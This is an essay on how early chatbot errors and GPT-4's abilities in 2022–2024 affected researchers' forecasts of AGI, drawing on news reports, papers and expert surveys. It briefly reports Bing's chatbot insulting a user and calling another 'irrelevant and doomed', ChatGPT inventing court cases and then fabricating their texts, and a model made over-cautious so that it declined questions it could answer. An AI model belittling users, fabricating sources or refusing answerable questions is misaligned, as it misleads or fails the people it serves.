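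The Reuters report by Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, gives a second cause for that loss, which people often attribute to one hallucination. In a presentation that morning, the company failed to explain when Google would add the technology to its search engine. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had shown a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, the day before. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%, although its chatbot used the same kind of technology and was prone to the same kind of error, so investors seem to have lost confidence in Google rather than in language models.

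Bing's chatbot soon had problems too. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* recounts that when a user asked about showings of a new film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing. Its replies became stranger in longer conversations. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (The New York Times, 16 February 2023), the journalist Kevin Roose described a long exchange in which the chatbot, calling itself Sydney, wrote of dark desires and declared its love for him. Months earlier, a test version had told a user in India that he was "irrelevant and doomed", according to another article in Fortune (2023).

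Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. Only the mistake about the year is clearly a hallucination, since a declaration of love is not a false claim about the world in the way a wrong date is. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, still used the same vocabulary when he told Roose that users could tease a model down a "hallucinatory path". Many readers remembered the Sydney affair because the chatbot seemed to have a personality, unlike a faulty search engine.

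The best-known case of harm was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a New York court. Roberto Mata, a passenger, sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT, which he told the court he had taken for a kind of super search engine. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that when the other side could not find the cases, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies, and it generated those as well. On 22 June Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but faulted the lawyers for failing to check the cases and then standing by them.

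### What the errors implied about AGI

Bender saw such errors as confirming a position she had taken before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to reproduce the patterns in people's messages. They argued that the octopus would never understand what the messages mean, because it has seen only their form. On this view, a language model is in the same position, and its true sentences show no more understanding than its false ones. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that such models are "not fit" for search because they are designed to make things up. Making a model more accurate would not answer this argument, so someone who accepts it should give progress in language models almost no weight in a forecast of AGI.

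Marcus made a similar forecast in the summer of 2023 in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, where he disagreed with technology executives who expected AGI within a few years. "I seriously doubt it," he wrote, listing hallucination first among the unsolved problems. He had complained about such errors for 22 years while others kept promising a solution, and he saw no concrete reason to think one was near. Making systems larger had helped with some faults but not others. A large and lasting fall in hallucination would count against his view that AGI will come later.

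The same article makes a separate economic argument, that companies will not earn a trillion dollars a year from a technology they cannot trust. This doesn't depend on whether the technology understands anything. A system could understand a good deal and still be too unreliable to earn that much, and a system that understands nothing could earn it if customers can catch its mistakes, as programmers already could with tools they were paying for.

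There was decent evidence that ChatGPT was often matching patterns when it appeared to reason. The column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* tested it on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant has a better chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained the standard version perfectly. The column then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching brings no advantage, and ChatGPT advised switching in all six, including one in which the host had already revealed the car.

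It was riskier to infer what later models could never do. According to the same column, producing text a word at a time works against new ideas and insights. In early 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger and three colleagues gave OpenAI's models a problem that specialists had tried hard to solve without success, and expected the models to fail. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that one model proposed an answer and an internal one then solved the whole problem. Whether or not that counts as understanding, the errors of 2022 were a poor guide to the limits of the method.

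Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make language models possible, thought the errors made the models look more human. In an interview with MIT Technology Review in May 2023, he preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use when someone fills a gap in memory with something false and believes it. He called confabulation a signature of human memory and said, "These models are doing something just like people." If people constantly misremember and still count as intelligent, then false answers alone cannot show that a machine isn't intelligent. People who had expected AGI later because of these errors would then have reason to expect it sooner.

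Hinton acknowledged that people usually confabulate more or less correctly, and thought the models needed practice. This difference between people and models matters more than he suggested, since someone who half remembers a legal case seldom makes up its full text on request. Similar mistakes are also weak evidence of similar ability, because different processes can go wrong in the same way. Hinton did shorten his own timeline that spring, but mainly for other reasons.

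The companies mostly treated hallucination as a defect that engineering could remove. After Bard's error, a Google spokesperson spoke of more rigorous testing. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reports that Microsoft planned to quadruple its grounding data, meaning text such as search results that it supplied to the model with each question. Its writer had just seen Bing, which could already search the web, say in a single reply that the football player Patrick Mahomes had won one Super Bowl and that he had won two. If hallucination is such a defect, its effect on a forecast of AGI depends on how long the repair will take. Someone who expects a repair within two years can nearly ignore hallucination, while someone who expects it to take twenty has a reason to put AGI later, at least if the definition of AGI requires work that nobody needs to check.

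Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who saw value in hallucination. At a conference in September 2023 he said that much of the value of these systems was related to the fact that they hallucinate, since databases already existed for looking things up and the power of the new systems lay in coming up with ideas. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed the thought in a post on X that December. He wrote that a language model is always dreaming, and that people complain of hallucination only when a dream turns out to be factually wrong. He placed the search engine at the other extreme, because it never dreams and can return only what it has stored. But he distinguished the model from the assistant that a company builds with it, and held that developers should fix hallucination in the assistant.

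This view can support either an earlier or a later forecast. A system that can produce what it has never seen has an ability that general intelligence presumably requires, which favors an earlier date. But if invention and error come from the same process, developers may not be able to suppress the errors without losing some of the invention, and reliable systems may take longer. OpenAI had already met a related difficulty when making its model more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer. Altman's remark is also easy to overgeneralize. The fake decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* were new but useless, and an invention becomes valuable when a person or another program can check it.

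### Whether confident errors looked intelligent

Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, told Quanta Magazine that in early 2023 a student handed her a paper with her name on it and said he had some questions. She had only a few minutes before class, so she leafed through it to refresh her memory, and everything looked like something she would write. The student then burst out laughing, because ChatGPT had written it. Her mistake suggests how a false text can raise a reader's opinion of a system, since the reader is impressed by the fluency and does not notice the falsehood.

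Later experiments support this. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They overlooked the errors 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, citing its comprehensiveness and articulate style. This sample was small, but Steyvers and colleagues found something similar in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Their participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

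Expressions of doubt have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. A chatbot that states falsehoods confidently therefore seems more capable than one that expresses doubt, unless users notice the errors.

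People can think much less of a system once they catch it making an error. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched a statistical formula make forecasts became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The experiments used numerical predictions, and people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that apologizes. If the result carries over, the same hallucination would make a system look better to a novice and worse to an expert in the subject. This would help explain why the academics who tested Galactica and the many users of ChatGPT reacted so differently to the same fault.

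Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults, and about two thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often were more inclined to think so. Using ChatGPT may have led people to this belief, or people who already saw chatbots that way may have used them more. Consciousness is different from intelligence, and the survey did not test whether false answers influenced these beliefs.

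None of these studies measured when participants expected AGI to arrive, and no published experiment appears to have compared people's timelines before and after they encountered a hallucination. Trust in ChatGPT's answers is at best a rough substitute, since a person can rely on it for recipes and have no opinion about AGI. Hallucination was in the headlines from the first week of December 2022, which suggests that knowing about the errors did not stop anyone who came to expect AGI sooner in the following months.

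## March to July 2023: GPT-4 and the researchers who changed their minds

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and people who paid for ChatGPT could use it the same day. Many of them had first tried a language model fifteen weeks earlier and could now compare it with a better one. Over the following months, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter publicly explained why they now expected human-level AI much sooner than before. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and Hofstadter is the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Their explanations are the most direct evidence of how emergence and hallucination affected anyone's forecast, though three eminent people are not a representative sample of the field.

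### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a series of exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the scores, with estimates of where they would fall among human candidates. Six of them are:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination (for lawyers) | 213 of 400, 10th percentile | 298 of 400, 90th percentile |
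| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, 40th percentile | 163, 88th percentile |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 of 170, 25th percentile | 163 of 170, 80th percentile |
| Advanced Placement Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 260, below 5th percentile | rating 392, below 5th percentile |

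GPT-4's gains were large but uneven. It did no better than its predecessor on English literature and remained among the weakest entrants in competitive programming.

Exam scores mean less if the questions were in the model's training text. OpenAI searched that text for copies, rescored each exam without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two results. The search matched strings of 50 characters, so it would have missed a reworded question.

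The bar exam result became the most famous. GPT-4's score of 298 was a comfortable pass, but Martinez (2024) later showed that its reported 90th percentile was too high. That percentile came from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Among first-time candidates, GPT-4 would have been at about the 62nd percentile, and among those who passed, at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays.

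OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale. One forecaster had used scaling laws to predict the model's abilities that February. *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4* explains that OpenAI had published too little for him to check all his predictions.

### One score that OpenAI predicted and one trend that reversed

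OpenAI had made forecasts of its own. It predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It then tried something harder, predicting how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from models with at most one thousandth of the compute. The team fitted the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes slow progress at low pass rates visible. A pass rate of 1% becomes 4.6 on this scale, and 10% becomes 2.3. Suppose the value for one problem halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The pass rate then goes from 1% to 10%, 32% and 56%. Someone who looked only at whether a model usually solves the problem would see a sudden new ability, while the formula describes a steady decline throughout.

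The team recorded its predictions before training finished, and most were accurate. But it left out the 15 hardest problems. It could also fit the formula only to problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many attempts, because a model that never succeeds has no measurable pass rate to extrapolate. The method therefore worked for abilities that small models already showed occasionally, and it could not test the cases that had most surprised researchers in 2022.

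The same report gives an example of a surprising result, on a task from a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Questions in the "hindsight neglect" task describe a bet, give its outcome and ask whether the player made the right decision. In one, a player has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of gaining $5, so taking the bet is a mistake even if the player wins. The worked examples in the prompt all have outcomes that match the odds, which can lead a model to judge the decision by the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had tended to do worse on this task as they grew, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it answered nearly every question correctly.

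On OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. OpenAI warned that the model still hallucinated and could be confidently wrong. On a sample of exam questions, the pre-trained model was well calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often they were right. The later training that made it a better assistant weakened this match. OpenAI also cautioned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would trust them more. OpenAI's report gave evidence both to people who expected AGI soon, because false answers were becoming rarer, and to skeptics, because the problem remained.

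### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

On 22 March, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of more than 150 pages about GPT-4. They argued that one could reasonably view the model as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and the researchers had used an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it.

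They did not have full details of the training data, so they assumed GPT-4 might have seen any standard benchmark. Instead, they made up new tasks and asked follow-up questions, an approach they thought closer to psychology than to machine learning. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists had signed in 1994, which describes a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, and learning quickly and from experience.

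In the best-known test in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The model had been trained only on text at that stage, but it produced a crude and recognizable animal, and its drawings improved over a month as OpenAI refined it. The researchers then altered the code, removed the part that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it placed the horn on the head. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top.

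A more conventional test used 100 programming problems that a practice website had published after GPT-4's pre-training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users, while a model from the GPT-3.5 series solved 19%. This is better evidence than the unicorn, because the problems were recent and anyone can check whether a program works.

The paper also describes GPT-4's weaknesses at length. Asked for the immediate answer to sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time, but it was almost always right when it wrote out the steps. Bubeck and colleagues blamed the way it produces text one word at a time, without planning ahead. They also showed it inventing facts. Given a short list of facts about a patient, GPT-4 wrote a medical note that included a body-mass index, although the list did not give the patient's height. When the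 researchers asked it to check the note in a separate session, it identified the unsupported number, which suggested to them that GPT-4 might help to catch hallucinations. They listed better judgment of its own confidence first among the improvements it needed to become a more complete AGI, and so saw hallucination as one of the things separating it from general intelligence.

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies turning research papers into public relations pitches. He pointed out that the paper describes its own approach as subjective and informal. Gary Marcus complained that scientists could not assess the claim without knowing what was in the training data. Testing the model on new tasks reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a task that is new to its inventor may resemble thousands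 on the web. Outsiders also could not repeat the tests, because OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it. The paper shows many striking successes but seldom gives the number of attempts behind them.

The definition also lists abilities without specifying how much of each a system needs. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 was poor at planning and did not learn from experience, though the list includes both abilities. GPT-4 falls far short of AGI by the much more specific definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is also mostly a study of one model, so it barely addresses emergence in the 2022 sense. Its case for AGI depends on the breadth of GPT-4's abilities and would be equally strong if they had all improved smoothly.

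### Hinton's reasons

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be "20 years or less" (Fortune, 2023). On 1 May he announced that he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him describing his previous estimate slightly differently, as "30 to 50 years or even longer away". On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

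Brown recounts in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had changed his mind about the relationship between human and digital intelligence. His reasons were mainly about how digital computers differ from brains. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them more intelligent, but he came to suspect that the networks already had a better way of learning. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can also study different material and then combine the changes to their connections, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language.

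The comparison of connections is weaker than it looks, because a large model knows more than a person partly because it has read thousands of times more text than anyone could in a lifetime. This suggests that it learns less from each sentence. Hinton answered in MIT Technology Review that in-context learning lets a trained model pick up a new task from a few examples, as people do. He had also been struck that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny.

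New abilities therefore contributed to Hinton's change of mind, but he did not argue from thresholds or unpredictability. To judge the pace of progress, he advised comparing the technology with that of five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards", which is to extend a trend. He did not treat false answers as strong evidence against an early date, since he saw them as something people produce too. He was much vaguer about danger than about timing. According to *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, when asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he put it "somewhere between 1% and 100%". Fortune reported that by April 2025 he thought AGI could come in ten years or less, which moved the latest year in his range from 2043 to 2035.

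### Bengio's reasons

Bengio gave the fullest account of how his view changed. Before 2023, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. "When ChatGPT came out, my immediate reaction was to look for its failures," he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He found that it gave incoherent answers in unusual cases, which suggested that it was still far from the deliberate reasoning psychologists call system 2 thinking.

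Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually did. He concluded that such systems had largely mastered language and could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress on reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little besides the computing power, the length of training and the data. He had also spent more than two years on his own method that might supply the missing reasoning. For these reasons he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence".

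The interval is surprisingly narrow, given that Bengio had just found that his previous estimate was probably wrong by decades. It leaves only a 10% chance for all dates before 2028 or after 2043. He described the change more loosely in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) puts his former estimate at a few decades to a century and his new one at a few years to a couple of decades.

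Emergence played a larger part in Bengio's change of mind than in Hinton's. Bengio told the senators that the method behind the chatbots was not revolutionary, but that combining it with so much data and computation had produced a "massive capability increase" that he had not expected. This is close to Anderson's idea that more can be different. But Bengio was thinking of only a few released models, and he did not claim that any ability had appeared abruptly at a particular scale. His surprise was evidence that his earlier forecast was poor, whether the models had improved gradually or suddenly.

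He had first seen hallucination as a reason for skepticism. He later noted that ChatGPT still sometimes confabulated, but he no longer judged the technology's potential mainly by its worst answers. He gave more weight to the fact that it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning, and he expected its successors to make fewer mistakes.

### Hofstadter's reasons

In June 2022, Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* described an email exchange about whether larger language models could eventually do all human intellectual work. Hofstadter, Marcus, Ernest Davis and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's mistakes, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. That month Hofstadter published nonsensical questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, and called the model clueless.

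A year later, in the June 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he sounded very different. He told Kim he had once thought it would take hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind existed, but he now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. When pressed on what "soon" meant, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty and part had no idea. He was expressing dread more than making a forecast, and he gave no probabilities.

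His reasons included a long series of defeats for his expectations. Computers had beaten the world champion at chess and then the best players of Go, and had learned to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. The design of language models also surprised him. Signals pass through the network in only one direction for each token, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. (Readers of a transcript on LessWrong objected that the model reads its own output before producing the next token, which gives it a kind of loop.)

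Hofstadter is the clearest case of a researcher to whom hallucination mattered. He had recently seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He called such answers nonsense but said they were "being reduced over time", and he found much of the rest coherent and sensible. As in 2022, the errors supported his skepticism. He thought the systems still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people, but he now thought this might change very soon.

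His change of mind was probably less sudden than it seemed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, when he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified of their work. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have strengthened an old fear and led him to voice it publicly.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

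Bengio told the Senate that all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award (himself, Hinton and LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist) now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He said that only Hinton believed researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, and that he and LeCun thought something was still missing from the machines' reasoning.

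LeCun was much more critical of language models themselves. In a talk at New York University in March 2023, he argued that they could not be made reliably factual without a major redesign. If each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 500 tokens has less than 1%. He also held that the models could not plan and that text alone taught them too little about the physical world. More of the same training would therefore not lead to human-level AI, regardless of how soon another method might.

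The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that a model can never recover from one. GPT-4 could sometimes recover, and often reached the correct answer when it wrote out the steps of a sum it had just got wrong. LeCun's other objections do not depend on the formula. Bengio shared part of them, since he also worried that reasoning was missing, but he still expected human-level AI within twenty years.

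Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, objected to interpreting a machine's exam results as one would a person's. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam does not test, but nobody had shown that this was true of a language model. Earlier in 2023, after a professor gave ChatGPT a high mark for its answer to a business school question, she reworded the problem and ChatGPT failed it. In May, she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, each based on a simple idea such as "inside" or "above". People solved 91% on average, while GPT-4 solved no more than about a third in any group of puzzles. The test was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which received the pictures as rows of numbers, but it showed that a model could outdo most law students on an exam and still fail at things most people find easy.

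Marcus thought GPT-4 was better than earlier models but had the same basic faults. In May 2022 he had offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and GPT-4 did not make him expect it sooner. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, his later reply to Hinton's comparison with human memory, argued that human errors are very different from a model's, because healthy people rarely make up detailed falsehoods for no reason, as a model once did when it stated that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. Marcus believed that models gave false answers because they did not keep track of facts, so fewer false answers on a test did not mean that developers had fixed the cause.

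The two groups disagreed less about what GPT-4 did than about which observations should count. Bengio and Hofstadter gave most weight to how much had improved in a short time, while Marcus and Mitchell gave most weight to the faults that remained after every improvement. How well the first approach works depends on whether the same methods can remove the remaining faults, and the results of spring 2023 could not settle that.

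### Emergence on television

On 16 April 2023, the CBS program *60 Minutes* introduced emergence to a mass audience. Its correspondent Scott Pelley said that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they aren't expected to have". He claimed, for example, that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali without being trained to know the language. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program could now translate "all of Bengali". Quartz noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed that experts did not fully understand such systems and called them a "black box".

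The program was PaLM, and Google had trained it on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team (and no relation to Melanie Mitchell), found in Google's own paper that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were in Bengali.

Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesperson said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, and that nobody had trained it to translate between them or to answer questions. That is a real finding, and "emergent" here means an ability that nobody trained for. The broadcast made the much stranger claim that a machine had acquired a language without seeing it. Emily Bender also asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. She remarked that "emergent properties" seemed to be "the respectable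 way of saying AGI", and some viewers would have understood the phrase that way.

Melanie Mitchell wrote on Twitter that the *60 Minutes* segment could serve as a case study in how not to cover AI, The Daily Beast reported. The broadcast did cover hallucination, though. In Rev's transcript, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, Pelley describes asking Bard about inflation. The chatbot wrote an essay and recommended five books, none of which existed. The broadcast was correct that these systems invented books, but it also told viewers that they taught themselves languages.

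### Two open statements and a proposal for regulation

In late March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the *GPT-4 Technical Report* and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It treated emergence as a reason for caution, asking developers to step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". It gave no date for AGI.

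Bengio signed the open letter. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Marcus also signed, although he did not think AGI was near, because he worried about what people would do with unreliable systems. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but because people signed for different reasons, that number does not measure how many had shortened their timelines.

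On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing did not necessarily mean believing that AGI was near, because the statement doesn't mention emergence or timing, and someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have agreed with it.

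In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the unpredictability of new abilities was a reason for legal regulation. They proposed rules for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They thought existing models probably lacked such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might have them.

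They described an "unexpected capabilities problem" with several causes. Skills such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian can improve suddenly, and developers cannot test every task, as Ganguli and colleagues had also warned. Users find better prompts after release, and connecting an old model to a search engine or other tools can give it abilities it lacked when its developer tested it. If a developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability, or thieves copy it, nobody can withdraw it. The group therefore wanted risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring afterwards.

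Only the first of these causes depends on sharp emergence. The others would remain even if every ability improved smoothly, so the proposal is stronger than its chart of sudden jumps suggests. Critics had begun to attribute those jumps to the choice of metric. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about a sharp measure, such as whether a car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure would predict it.

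They considered regulating models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, forty times as much compute as the largest PaLM, because more compute generally brings broader and deeper abilities. The proposal thus assumed that scale is a good guide to a model's overall power but not to its particular skills. These assumptions are compatible, but they make any threshold a guess, since a dangerous skill could appear below it. The group also warned that better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the same compute, so a fixed threshold would become outdated. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the same threshold, above which developers had to report on their models to the US government.

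## How far forecasts moved between 2022 and 2024

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter explained their changes of mind in detail, but researchers who kept their old views had less reason to give interviews. Measuring a change across the field requires asking a large sample of researchers the same question before and after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, came close to this by surveying AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release, and again in October 2023.

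### Expectations before ChatGPT

Grace and others had first run the survey in 2016, with 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The researchers' combined forecast, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019 and again got a date near 2060, although they had reworded the definition of HLMI.

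*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports earlier dates from an older survey. In 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050. That is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Even so, the date of 2047 that AI Impacts reported after ChatGPT had a precedent among experts.

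The American public expected HLMI much sooner than researchers did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a sample of Americans in 2018, and GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports their combined forecast as a 50% chance by 2026. That was 35 years earlier than the researchers' date, even though the answers were combined in the same way. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question, so the forecast may not be a good guide to how they would plan their lives. But given this result, a member of the public who told a pollster in 2023 that AGI was near may have already thought so in 2018.

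In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language. The doctoral student Liam Dugan remembered this survey for its "completely crazy side". It asked for opinions rather than dates, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Only 17% agreed that scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field, while respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. Researchers who doubted scaling therefore tended to underestimate the size of their majority.

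AI Impacts sent a survey to 4,271 researchers that summer and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August. Its report, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, which Grace's team later corrected to 2060. The report describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys. After the correction, the forecast date was one year earlier than in 2016, over a period in which GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM appeared.

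### The same questions in October 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
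| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The year by which HLMI was forecast to have a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey, but over half of that change only reversed the previous one. Between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved more than 25 years later, for no obvious reason. Grace and colleagues also note that the 2023 forecast for a 10% chance of full automation was 2037, which was later than the 2016 forecast. The 13-year change in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a better measure of how opinion moved after ChatGPT, because previous HLMI forecasts had been stable.

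Researchers still disagreed widely. The 2023 survey estimates the average opinion more precisely than the 2022 survey did, but Grace and colleagues warn that the added precision comes from the larger sample and that individual forecasts had not converged.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed surprisingly little. Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. Most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their dates could not move as far, but that only partly explains the small change. The wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, from 38 years to 24. If the wait for a task expected in 2032 had shrunk in the same proportion, its date would have moved about three years earlier, to 2029.

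Researchers therefore changed their view of general intelligence more than their view of the separate things a machine would have to learn. One possible reason is that ChatGPT made it easier to imagine a single system doing every task, which would be a sensible response to a chatbot whose most striking quality was its breadth. Another is that people may answer a question about all human work from their general mood about AI, but consider the task itself when asked about something specific, such as laundry. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

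### Whether the sample changed

A combined forecast can also move because different people answer. In 2022 the survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that widening the sample had no notable effect on the opinions reported. The response rates were similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

Where respondents had studied made more difference. Those whose undergraduate education was in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the combined date might have moved about two years earlier, far short of 13 years.

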